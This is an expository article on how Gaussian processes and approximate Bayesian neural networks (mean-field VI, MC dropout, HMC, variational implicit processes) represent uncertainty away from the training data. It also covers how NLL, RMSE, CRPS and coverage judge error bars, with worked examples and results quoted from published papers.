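# Predictive uncertainty away from the training data: approximate Bayesian neural networks compared with Gaussian processes

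## What the two methods compute, and what each does where data are missing

Gaussian processes (GPs) and Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) are statistical models for regression, the task of predicting a continuous quantity, such as temperature or price, from other measurements. For each input, they return a probability distribution instead of the single number an ordinary regression model returns. The centre of the distribution is the prediction, and its width gives the error bar. A GP puts a distribution directly on functions, while a BNN puts one on the weights of a neural network, and therefore on the functions the network can compute.

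Error bars matter most where observations are missing, such as the month when an instrument failed, the untested middle of a range of doses, or the year after the last record. Ideally, the bars widen there. A GP gives their width by a formula, which anyone can trace back to the assumption behind it. A BNN has no such formula, so practitioners approximate, and approximations that take little computation can give error bars in a gap that an exact solution of the same model would not.

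### Noise and epistemic uncertainty

The usual starting point is that each observation y equals an unknown function plus noise, y = f(x) + ε, where ε is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². Two things then make a future observation uncertain. Nobody knows f exactly, and even someone who did would still face the noise. Write θ for the unknown quantities in the model, such as the weights of a network. The variance of a new observation at x splits into

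(average over θ of the noise variance) + (variance over θ of the predicted mean).

The second term is the epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would reduce. If a thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of half a degree, a thousand readings at one spot bring the epistemic variance there close to zero, but the next reading still has a variance of 0.25.

The boundary between the two terms depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is noise in a model that leaves out the mechanics of the throw but predictable in principle in one that includes them. A regression model can treat a wiggle in the data as signal or as noise, and the choice changes its error bars everywhere, including where there are no data.

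### The Gaussian process

A GP is a collection of random variables, one for each possible input, of which any finite number have a joint Gaussian distribution. Two ingredients fix it: a mean function, which most users set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

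Here s² is the function's variance before any data are observed, and ℓ is the length-scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. Under this kernel, function values are almost the same at nearby inputs and almost independent at inputs several length-scales apart.

Since everything is Gaussian, conditioning on n observations takes only linear algebra. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on GPs, derive the posterior mean and variance of the function at a new input x₀:

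m(x₀) = k₀ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x₀) = k(x₀, x₀) − k₀ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k₀

K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, k₀ is the vector of kernel values between x₀ and each training input, I is the identity matrix, and y holds the observed values. The variance v(x₀) includes only epistemic uncertainty; the variance of a new noisy observation is v(x₀) + σ².

The posterior variance is the prior variance minus a term for what the observations contribute. Far from all data, the entries of k₀ go to zero, so this term vanishes and the variance returns to s². The mean returns to zero, whatever trend the data were following. The observed values y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance, so with the kernel held fixed, the error bars depend on the locations of the measurements, not their values.

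The formulas are exact, but computing them takes time that grows with the cube of the number of observations and memory that grows with the square (Ma, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2019, *Variational Implicit Processes*). Ten times the data therefore takes a thousand times as long. For large data sets, people use sparse GPs, which summarise the data through a smaller set of points or functions.

### Two observations and a gap

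The smallest possible gap has one observation on either side. Take a squared-exponential kernel with variance 1 and length-scale 1, noise-free observations at −d and d, and ask for the variance at 0. Each observation has covariance exp(−d²/2) with the function at 0, and the two observations have covariance exp(−2d²) with each other. Putting these into the formula gives

v(0) = 1 − 2 exp(−d²) / (1 + exp(−2d²)).

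Only the ratio of d to ℓ matters, so the same expression covers other length-scales once d/ℓ replaces d.

| Distance d to each observation | Length-scale ℓ | Variance at 0 | Standard deviation at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With ℓ = 1, the GP behaves as one would hope. Its variance in the middle of a gap is small when the gap is narrow and nearly back to the prior value of 1 when the gap is wide. However, the three rows with d = 1 have observations in the same places, and the variance between them is 0.03, 0.35 or 0.96 depending on the length-scale. The GP's uncertainty in a gap therefore reflects an assumption built into the kernel.

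In practice users seldom fix the length-scale by hand. They choose the value that maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model gave to the observed values before seeing them:

log p(y | X) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π.

Fitting the length-scale by marginal likelihood makes a GP's error bars depend on the observed values. In the earlier example of two noise-free observations, with the prior variance kept at 1, suppose both values equal 1. The marginal likelihood then rises without limit as the length-scale grows, and the fitted variance at 0 goes to zero. If the values are instead 1 and −1, the marginal likelihood is highest as the length-scale shrinks towards zero, and the fitted variance goes to 1. Two points are too few for fitting a length-scale in practice, but real data sets have the same effect to a lesser degree, so a GP fitted to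 smooth data has narrower error bars across gaps than one fitted to jagged data.

Rasmussen and Williams also show how a wrong length-scale affects the noise estimate. They generated data from a GP with length-scale 1, signal standard deviation 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1, then fixed the length-scale at other values and refitted the other two parameters. At a length-scale of 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005. The model fitted every small discrepancy as signal, and its error bars widened quickly between the points. At a length-scale of 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, and the model fitted the same data as a slowly varying curve with a lot of noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for these alternatives. However, the data came from the right kernel, and the marginal likelihood can only be used to compare kernels that the user supplies.

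### The Bayesian neural network

A neural network computes a function f_θ(x) by alternating weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers by zero. Ordinary training finds one good setting of the weights and biases θ. A BNN starts instead from a prior distribution p(θ), usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and applies Bayes' rule to the data D:

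p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

To predict at x₀ it averages over all weight settings, each counted by its posterior probability:

p(y₀ | x₀, D) = ∫ p(y₀ | x₀, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

A BNN approximates the integral by drawing M values of θ from the posterior and averaging the M predictions. The spread of the M predicted means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Where there are data, the posterior gives more probability to networks that pass near them, so the draws agree. In a gap the draws may differ, and their spread is the BNN's error bar.

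The posterior is hard to compute because it requires p(D), the integral of p(D | θ)p(θ) over every possible weight setting. If the output were linear in θ, as in regression with fixed basis functions, Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior would give a Gaussian posterior in closed form. In a network, the weights of one layer multiply the outputs of the layer before, so the output is not linear in θ and the posterior has no such closed form. A small network with one input, 50 hidden units and one output has 151 parameters, so a grid with ten values per parameter would need 10¹⁵¹ evaluations. Exchanging two hidden units along with their weights also leaves the function unchanged, so the posterior contains 50! (about 3 × 10⁶⁴) equivalent copies of every solution.

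The scale of the prior also needs care. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for four hidden layers of 50 units, a standard normal prior on every weight implies a standard deviation of about a thousand for the function's value at the origin. They instead divide the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer, which keeps the function at a reasonable size however wide the layers are.

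### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior by the closest member of some simpler family of distributions. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log-ratio between two densities. Write q(θ) for a candidate. The divergence from q to the posterior involves the unknown p(D), but only as a constant, so minimising it amounts to maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

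ELBO(q) = Σₙ E_q[log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)).

The sum rewards weight distributions that fit the data, and the KL term penalises departure from the prior. With Gaussian noise each data term comes to

−[(yₙ − mean of f at xₙ)² + variance of f at xₙ] / 2σ²

plus a constant. The ELBO thus charges directly for predictive variance at the training inputs. It has no term for the variance in a gap. Whatever happens there is a side effect of how the weights settled in order to satisfy the data and the prior. That much holds for exact inference as well; the difference is that the exact posterior can arrange its weights freely, and q can use only the arrangements in its family.

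Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) restricts q to independent Gaussians, one for each weight. Training learns each Gaussian's mean and variance by drawing weights from q and following the gradient of the ELBO. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that this doubles the number of parameters. Much of MFVI's appeal is that it runs on ordinary neural-network software. Because the Gaussians are independent, it cannot represent any correlation between weights.

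A linear model with two weights, f = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, shows the effect of that loss. Each weight has prior variance 1, and all training inputs lie on the line x₁ = x₂, so the data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. Suppose the data raise the precision (one over the variance) along this diagonal from 1 to 21. For an input of unit length, the exact predictive variance is then 1/21, or about 0.05, along the diagonal and still 1 at right angles to it. Independent Gaussians cannot match this if they must also fit the unconstrained difference, because the closest fit in KL divergence gives each weight a variance of 1/11, which makes the predictive variance about 0.09 in every direction. This is nearly twice the exact value along the diagonal, and one eleventh of the exact value at right angles to it, where there are no data.

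Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that this pattern holds generally for Bayesian linear regression with equal prior variances. MFVI's predictive variance is at least as large as the exact variance when averaged over the training inputs, and at most as large when averaged equally over inputs from all directions. Textbooks usually say that MFVI underestimates uncertainty, which is true of the weights but not always of predictions.

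The excess grows with the number of weights. When the same information along a single direction is spread over 1,024 weights instead of two, the MFVI variance rises to 0.98, about what it would be with no data, while the exact variance along the data stays at 0.05. Odgers and colleagues saw something similar when they fitted a one-dimensional curve with radial basis functions. MFVI matched the exact answer well with 16 functions but greatly inflated the error bars at the data with 1,024, though the exact answer had hardly changed. The theorem is for linear models and does not by itself extend to neural networks. Still, *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same two faults in BNNs: variational error bars tend to be too wide compared with careful sampling, and they often fail to grow where data are sparse.

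### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique that sets a random share p of the hidden units to zero at each step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. It is normally turned off for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout, which some papers call variational dropout, leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

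One can read dropout as variational inference with an unusual family, in which each unit's outgoing weights are either at their learned values or all zero. The training objective resembles an evidence lower bound (ELBO), although Foong and colleagues note that it is not strictly one. Training learns the weights, and the user often fixes the dropout probability p in advance.

That has an odd consequence for the error bars. In a network with one hidden layer whose inputs are not subject to dropout, let unit i have output hᵢ(x) and outgoing weight wᵢ. The variance of the prediction is then

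p(1 − p) Σᵢ wᵢ² hᵢ(x)².

No term in this expression depends directly on the number of observations. The spread is large where active units have large weights, and data affect it only by changing the weights. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, cited by Foong and colleagues, observed that duplicating the whole data set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. In the linear case, the uncertainty does not fall as data accumulate if the dropout rate and the regularisation stay fixed. A user can adjust both, so the common procedure has this fault but perhaps not every version does.

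### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) assumes no simple family. It produces a long sequence of weight settings whose distribution approaches the exact posterior. The method treats θ as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is −log p(θ | D), so that good weight settings lie in the valleys. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a random momentum for the particle.
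2. Follow its motion for a number of small steps, using the slope of the landscape.
3. Accept or reject the end point by a rule that corrects for the error of the finite steps.

The unknown p(D) shifts the log posterior by the same amount everywhere, so it doesn't affect the slopes. Because the particle follows these slopes, it can travel far and still reach plausible weights, whereas a random walk would stay near its starting point.

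Each small step of HMC needs a gradient over the full data set. HMC is guaranteed to converge to the posterior only as the number of steps grows without limit, so a finite chain may miss part of it. Foong and colleagues ran HMC only on networks with one or two hidden layers, because they could not ensure convergence in larger ones. Researchers therefore use HMC mostly on small problems, where they can check MFVI and dropout against its near-exact results.

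### The infinitely wide network

GPs provide a second reference for wide networks. The output of a network with one hidden layer is the sum of its N hidden units' activations, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. Under the prior, these N terms are independent and identically distributed. If each outgoing weight has variance ω/N, then by the central limit theorem the sum becomes Gaussian as N grows, and the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a GP. Radford Neal showed this in the 1990s.

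Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks by letting the layers grow infinite one after another. The kernel of each layer follows from the kernel of the layer below:

k_next(x, x′) = β + ω E[φ(z) φ(z′)],

where β is the prior variance of the biases, φ the nonlinear function, and z and z′ are Gaussian with the covariance that the lower kernel gives them. After the last layer one puts the kernel into the GP formulas and has the exact Bayesian prediction of an infinitely wide network without training anything. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved the harder case in which all layers widen together. They also compared finite BNNs, sampled by Monte Carlo, with the corresponding GPs on six data sets and found close agreement on five.

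Those theorems concern the prior, but error bars come from the posterior. In *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) showed that if the prior over functions converges to a GP, the exact posterior converges to that GP's posterior. This holds for any continuous and bounded likelihood, including Gaussian noise. They checked the result on a small data set, using networks with three hidden layers. At each of the widths 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, they drew two million weight settings from the prior and kept each with a probability that rose with its fit to the data. This left between 3,187 and 8,596 settings at each width. The mean and variance of the predictions from these settings moved towards those of the GP posterior as the width increased.

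The same paper also shows that, in the infinite-width limit, the posterior over any finite set of weights is the same as the prior, even though the function has fitted the data. The authors warn that we can infer little from this about any particular finite network. But it does suggest that a wide network stores what it has learned in the joint arrangement of very many weights, and MFVI discards such arrangements.

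The Gaussian process limit holds only under certain conditions. For one hidden layer, *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives Neal's condition that the outgoing weights have a common bounded variance that shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), heavy-tailed stable priors lead to other kinds of random process. The limit also describes exact inference, so an MFVI or dropout posterior need not follow it.

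Under those conditions, the limiting GP is very useful for checking approximate BNNs. It has the same prior as a wide BNN and can be solved exactly, so a marked difference between it and an approximate BNN suggests a fault in the approximation. The limiting GP is different from the squared-exponential GP in the earlier example. For a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, the recursion gives a prior variance at x of β + (ω/2)(β + ωx²), which keeps growing with distance from the origin, whereas the variance of a squared-exponential GP levels off at s². Both GPs can be solved exactly, but they give different uncertainties far from the data.

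### Three causes of bad error bars

A BNN can be too confident in a gap in the training data because of its prior, its approximating family or the optimisation. Foong and colleagues separate the last two by asking first whether the family contains a good approximation, and then whether the method selects it.

Exact computation does not correct a bad prior or, for a GP, a bad kernel. An exact GP whose length-scale is four times too long, for example, is overconfident in every gap. If HMC or the limiting GP gives the same poor error bars as the approximation, this indicates that the prior or kernel is at fault.

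If the approximating family causes the error, no setting of its parameters gives the right variance, so longer training or a better optimiser cannot help. One can test for this without the ELBO by fitting the parameters directly to the desired variance function. Foong and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, independent Gaussian weights and dropout both fail in this way in some simple gaps in the data.

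The problem lies in optimisation when the variational family contains a good approximation but training doesn't find it. Either the optimiser got stuck, or the ELBO is higher for a worse distribution. One can distinguish these cases by starting training from a distribution that already has the right variance and checking whether training moves away from it.

Foong and colleagues acknowledge that an unreasonable prior and poor inference might also offset each other, producing useful error bars that bear little resemblance to the exact Bayesian ones. A good result on one data set therefore does not establish that the inference worked, though that may not matter to a user who cares only about that data set.

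### What sensible growth can mean

Error bars need not be wider in a gap between observations than at the observations themselves. For example, take the straight-line model f(x) = a + bx, give a and b prior variance 1, and observe the function at −1 and 1 with noise variance 0.1. The exact epistemic variance is (1 + x²)/21, which is 0.10 at the observations and 0.05 midway between them. A GP with a squared-exponential kernel of variance 1 and length-scale 1, given the same two observations, has a variance of 0.09 at the observations and 0.40 at the midpoint. The two models nearly agree at the observations but differ by a factor of eight at the midpoint. Both variances are exact under their own priors and no observation favours either model, but the narrower error bars are right if the true function is a line.

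"Sensible" can therefore mean several things. It can mean in-between uncertainty, where the variance is higher in the gap than at its edges, a reasonable requirement if one believes the function might bend there. It can mean agreement with exact inference under the same prior. Foong and colleagues use this standard, which tests the approximation but not the prior. Or it can mean coverage, which is measured by hiding the observations in a region, fitting the model to the rest and counting how many hidden values fall inside the model's stated intervals. Coverage tests the prior and the inference together, but only against one function in one region.

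In a small test, Haußmann and colleagues fitted four methods to one-dimensional data from a limited range: an exact GP, a network trained with mean-field variational inference (MFVI), an ensemble of networks penalized for being too similar, and a network with conformal intervals, whose width depends on the network's errors on a separate calibration set. For test points inside the range, all four methods had close to the stated coverage. When the test set also included points outside the range, the coverage of all four, including the exact GP, clearly differed from the stated level.

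## What negative log-likelihood and RMSE measure

Experiments that compare BNNs with GPs usually report root mean squared error (RMSE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out data. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between the observed values and the predicted means. It doesn't depend on the predicted uncertainty, so doubling every error bar would leave it unchanged. NLL is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability density at the observed value, averaged over the test set. It depends on both the mean and the width of the predictive distribution, and lower is better. Some papers reverse the sign and report test log-likelihood.

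### The formula

If a model predicts a Gaussian with mean m and variance σ², the NLL of an observation y is

½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − m)² / 2σ².

Here σ² is the full variance of a new observation, epistemic uncertainty plus noise. Increasing σ² raises the first term and lowers the second. If the model predicts the same σ² everywhere, the average NLL over the test set is ½ ln(2πσ²) + MSE/(2σ²), where MSE is the mean squared error. The derivative with respect to σ² is zero at σ² = MSE, which gives the minimum. The NLL there is ln(RMSE) + 1.42, the lowest that any Gaussian model with constant variance can reach at that RMSE.

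A model can improve its NLL without changing its RMSE by varying its predicted standard deviation across inputs. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 at half the inputs and 3 at the other half. The RMSE is 2.24, and the best constant standard deviation gives an NLL of 2.22. Predicting the correct standard deviation at each input lowers the NLL to 1.97 and leaves the RMSE unchanged. *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts* shows that NLL and RMSE must rank two Gaussian forecasts the same way when both use the same constant standard deviation.

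*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard justification for NLL. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if no other distribution scores as well. NLL is strictly proper, and its expected value exceeds the minimum by the KL divergence between the true distribution and the stated one. Squared error is proper but not strictly so, because every distribution with the right mean gets the same score.

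### The cost of a wrong width

Suppose the predicted mean is right and the errors are Gaussian, but the model states a standard deviation k times the true one. The expected NLL then exceeds its minimum by

ln k + 1/(2k²) − ½.

| k | ln k | 1/(2k²) | Excess NLL | Values inside the stated 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 50.00 | 47.2 | 13% |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 2.00 | 0.81 | 59% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 90% |
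| 2 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 1.81 | 100% |

RMSE is the same in every row. The penalty in negative log-likelihood grows only with the logarithm of the factor when error bars are too wide, but with the square of the factor when they are too narrow. Error bars that are ten times too narrow therefore receive 26 times the penalty of error bars that are ten times too wide. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani proved in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) that the asymmetry runs in this direction for the normal, exponential, Laplace and several other families of distributions, though not for all.

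A few points can dominate the average NLL. A well-calibrated model that predicts a standard deviation of 1 for each of 100 test points has an average NLL of about 1.42. If one observation instead lies 20 standard deviations from its predicted mean, that point alone adds 201 to the total, and the average rises to 3.4.

Gneiting and Raftery studied 16,015 two-day-ahead forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each consisting of five runs of a weather model from different starting conditions. The average of the five runs had an RMSE of 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread among the runs was only 2.13, too small by a factor of about 1.55. Gneiting and Raftery then turned each forecast into a Gaussian and looked for the common factor by which to multiply the standard deviations to get the best score. The best factor under NLL was 2.41. They attributed the gap between 2.41 and 1.55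 to cases in which the five runs nearly coincided, where only a large factor could avoid an enormous penalty. They also tried averaging the density itself, without the logarithm, which is not a proper score. The best factor under that score was 0.05, which leaves almost no uncertainty in the forecasts.

### A better RMSE with a worse NLL

The two measures can disagree sharply about the same pair of models. Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), in *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes*, trained several kinds of network on Yacht, a small data set for predicting the water resistance of sailing yachts from their hull shape and speed. One was an ordinary network with a single best setting of the weights (a point estimate), and another was a BNN trained with MFVI. Both had two hidden layers of ten units. The results are means over five runs, with standard deviations:

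| | RMSE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.52 ± 0.20 | 16.18 ± 15.06 |
| MFVI | 0.68 ± 0.10 | 1.08 ± 0.05 |

The point estimate predicted the values more accurately than MFVI. With a constant predicted standard deviation equal to its RMSE, its NLL would have been about 0.77, lower than MFVI's. Its actual NLL was 16.18, which would correspond to a constant standard deviation of about 0.09, a sixth of its RMSE. MFVI's NLL is close to the lowest that a constant standard deviation allows at its RMSE, which is about 1.03.

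A likely cause is that the point estimate has no epistemic uncertainty, so its error bars include only noise. If the network fits the training data very closely, the noise level it learns there will be too small for new data. Ortega and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting in a reduced version of their method, whose NLL on Yacht was −1.18 on the training data and 6.16 on the test data. The spread of 15.06 across the five runs is almost as large as the mean, so the point estimate's NLL is a poor predictor of a sixth run's result. Still, its error bars were clearly too narrow in at least some of the five runs.

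### What NLL cannot show

NLL combines accuracy with calibration, the agreement between stated uncertainty and actual errors. A model with the smallest possible errors that states half the right standard deviation has an NLL 0.81 above the minimum. So does a model whose errors are 2.24 times as large but whose error bars are correct. Which model is better depends on whether the user needs good predictions or good error bars. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the GP with the worse RMSE has the better NLL. It fits two GPs to 100 noisy points on a sine curve. The one with the better NLL has a squared-exponential kernel and predicts values near zero everywhere, with an RMSE of 0.737. The other has a periodic kernel and recovers the curve, with an RMSE of 0.355, but its noise was fixed at far too high a level.

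A lower NLL also does not mean that an approximation is closer to the exact posterior. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to ten points, using a model of the correct form, and compared the exact posterior with variational approximations whose variances they had deliberately enlarged. Some of these approximations had a clearly better NLL than the exact posterior. With so few data, the exact posterior happened to lie some way from the true line, and a more diffuse distribution gave the true line more weight. In another example, the model wrongly assumed constant noise. The exact posterior's 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07, while the interval from the approximation with the best NLL was −0.29 to 1.99, too wide to establish that the slope was positive. NLL compares predictions with data, so checking how well MFVI approximates a BNN's posterior requires a comparison with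 HMC or another near-exact reference. Deshpande and colleagues still consider NLL a reasonable measure when the aim is prediction.

NLL depends on the units of the target. Multiplying all the targets by c adds ln c, so changing from metres to millimetres adds 6.9 to every model's NLL without changing the predictions themselves. The differences between models on the same data stay the same, but an NLL in original units is not comparable with one from a paper that rescaled its targets. A negative NLL only means that the typical density was above 1.

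For BNNs there is a further ambiguity, because the prediction is an average over sampled networks and there are two common ways to turn it into a density. The mixture version averages the densities of the individual networks and then takes the logarithm. The Gaussian version first replaces the mixture by one Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Suppose two sampled networks predict −1 and 1, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.2:

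| Observed value | Mixture NLL | Gaussian NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.42 |
| 0 | 11.81 | 0.94 |

The two versions are nearly equal where the sampled networks agree closely and differ most where the networks disagree, as one hopes they will in a gap in the training data. Averaging the NLLs of the individual networks, as the data term of the ELBO does, gives a third value, which is never lower than the mixture version.

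The choice of test points matters most for gaps in the training data. Ortega and colleagues, like many others, test on a random tenth of each data set, so most test points lie among the training points. Suppose 2% of them fall in a sparse region where the model predicts half the correct standard deviation, and the model is perfect everywhere else. Its average NLL rises by only 0.016, while the standard error of that average on a test set of 100 points is about 0.07. A model can therefore have an excellent NLL on a random split and poor error bars in every gap, which is why some benchmarks hold out a whole region instead.

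### Coverage

Coverage, the share of held-out values that fall inside the stated intervals, assesses the error bars more directly. It has the same meaning in any units. A value just outside its interval counts the same as one a hundred standard deviations away, so no single point can dominate coverage, but coverage also doesn't show how large the misses are.

Error bars can also have correct coverage overall but be wide in the wrong places. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series in which the uncertainty about the next value depends on the current one, and compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 forecasts. The first used the true distribution of the next value. The second had constant endpoints, taken from the long-run distribution of the series. The third was designed to be as narrow as possible on average while keeping its coverage, and it shrank to a single point when the uncertainty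 was greatest.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Constant endpoints | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

If intervals are judged only by coverage and average width, the one that shrinks to nothing when it is most needed looks best. The interval score corrects this by adding a penalty to the width for each miss. At the 95% level, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the value fell outside the interval. When an experiment leaves a gap in the training data, it is simpler to compute coverage separately inside the gap. However, intervals tend to miss neighbouring points in a gap together, because those points lie on the same stretch of the function. A hundred held-out values in one gap therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent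 ones.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures accuracy and width together, as NLL does, but reacts less to extreme errors. Let F(t) be the probability that the model gave to values up to t. The CRPS of an observation y is

∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt,

where 1{t ≥ y} is 1 if t is at least y and 0 otherwise. Equivalently, it is the average distance from the model's random draws to y, minus half the average distance between two draws. One can therefore estimate it from a BNN's sampled predictions, with noise added, without first choosing a density formula. Lower is again better, and the score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. It has the units of the target, and for a prediction without any uncertainty it reduces to the absolute error.

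For an observation 20 stated standard deviations from a Gaussian's mean, the CRPS is about 19 standard deviations, whereas the squared term in the NLL is 200. In the air-pressure study, CRPS was best at a factor of 1.62, close to the 1.55 that the RMSE suggested. For anyone worried about overconfidence, the drawback of this milder penalty is that CRPS penalises overconfidence less than underconfidence, the reverse of NLL. Buchweitz and colleagues proved that this holds whatever the shape of the distribution. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, stating half the true standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by 0.05 true standard deviations, and stating twice the true one raises it by 0.09. At a tenth and ten times the true value, the increases are 0.18 and 1.81. An average CRPS also gives most weight to targets with large values, according to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils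 in R* (2022), a guide to forecast-scoring software.

On Yacht, CRPS reverses the ranking by NLL, with 0.20 for the point estimate and 0.37 for MFVI. Ortega and colleagues also measured how far the coverage of central intervals departed from the stated level, and the point estimate again did better, at 0.099 against 0.229. If its error bars were a sixth of the right size everywhere, a 90% interval would contain only about 22% of the values, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. More likely, its error bars were adequate at most test points and far too narrow at a few. MFVI avoided those misses, which NLL penalizes heavily, but its intervals matched the errors less well overall.

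## A cosine curve with few observations at its edges

Random test splits put most test points among the training points. Ma and colleagues avoided this with a synthetic test in which the data thin out gradually. They drew 300 inputs from a standard normal distribution and generated the targets from

y = cos(5x) / (|x| + 1) + ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise. The test inputs were 1,000 evenly spaced points from −3 to 3. With inputs drawn this way, one expects about 286 of the 300 observations between −2 and 2, and only three or four beyond ±2.5, where a sixth of the test points lie. The curve is a wave with a period of about 1.26, whose crests shrink from a height of 1 at the centre to 0.29 near x = 2.5.

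The comparison included three models. The first was a BNN with one input, two hidden layers of ten units and one output, trained with Monte Carlo dropout. The second was an exact GP whose kernel was the sum of a squared-exponential part and a periodic part, with settings chosen by marginal likelihood. The third was the variational implicit process (VIP), the method the paper introduced, which started from a BNN with the same architecture as the first.

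### How VIP turns a network into a GP

An implicit process is a random function that one can sample even if one cannot write down its probability density. A BNN prior qualifies, since any draw of the weights gives a function. VIP works from such draws:

1. Draw S = 20 settings of the weights from the prior, which gives 20 functions f₁, …, f₂₀.
2. Compute their average, m(x) = (1/S) Σ fₛ(x), and the deviation of each function from it, Δₛ(x) = fₛ(x) − m(x).
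3. Estimate the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs as K(x, x′) = (1/S) Σ Δₛ(x) Δₛ(x′).
4. Replace the BNN prior by the GP with mean m and kernel K.
5. Write this GP as f(x) = m(x) + (1/√S) Σ aₛ Δₛ(x), where the coefficients aₛ are independent standard normal variables, and fit the coefficients to the data by Bayesian linear regression.
6. Adjust the parameters of the weight prior to raise an approximation to the GP's marginal likelihood, then return to step 1 with new draws.

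The prediction at x is Gaussian. If the fitted coefficients have mean μ and covariance Σ, and φ(x) is the vector of values Δₛ(x)/√S, the predicted mean is m(x) + φ(x)ᵀμ and the epistemic variance is φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). The network thus supplies 20 random functions, and a GP uses them to make the prediction. VIP's results are often listed under "BNN", which can mislead because no step computes a posterior over the network's weights.

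The GP in step 4 has the smallest KL divergence from the BNN prior of any GP, because it has the same mean and covariance. Ma and colleagues show that the divergence between the priors also bounds the divergence between the posteriors. By the chain rule for KL divergences, this bound holds on average over data sets simulated from the BNN, so the GP posterior may still match the BNN posterior poorly for a particular data set. *Function-space Inference with Sparse Implicit Processes*, a 2021 paper on a related method, points out another limitation, that VIP's predictions are always Gaussian. The BNN's own predictions can be skewed or have two peaks.

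The kernel also has low rank. The 20 deviations sum to zero, so at most 19 are independent, and every function VIP can produce is the average m plus a combination of those 19. Ma and colleagues add a constant to the kernel when x = x′ in the implementation, which compensates somewhat for the small number of draws. The constant raises the variance at each input separately, much as extra noise would.

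### Scores and error bars

In the plots, VIP's error bars widened smoothly towards |x| = 3, and its mean followed the true curve best. Ma and colleagues judged the dropout network's uncertainty clearly worse. The GP had a better mean than the dropout network, but it overfitted the data and gave poor error bars around |x| = 2.5. The models rank in the same order by score. The last column is ln(RMSE) + 1.42, the minimum for a constant predicted width.

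| Model | RMSE | NLL | Lowest NLL with constant width |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | 0.140 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| Exact GP | 0.152 | −0.27 | −0.46 |
| Dropout network | 0.161 | −0.07 | −0.41 |

VIP's NLL is slightly lower than it could have been with any constant width, so its error bars were wider in roughly the right places. The GP and the dropout network would each have scored better with a constant width equal to their RMSE. VIP's NLL was 0.33 lower than the GP's. About 0.08 of that difference comes from VIP's smaller errors, and the rest comes from the widths.

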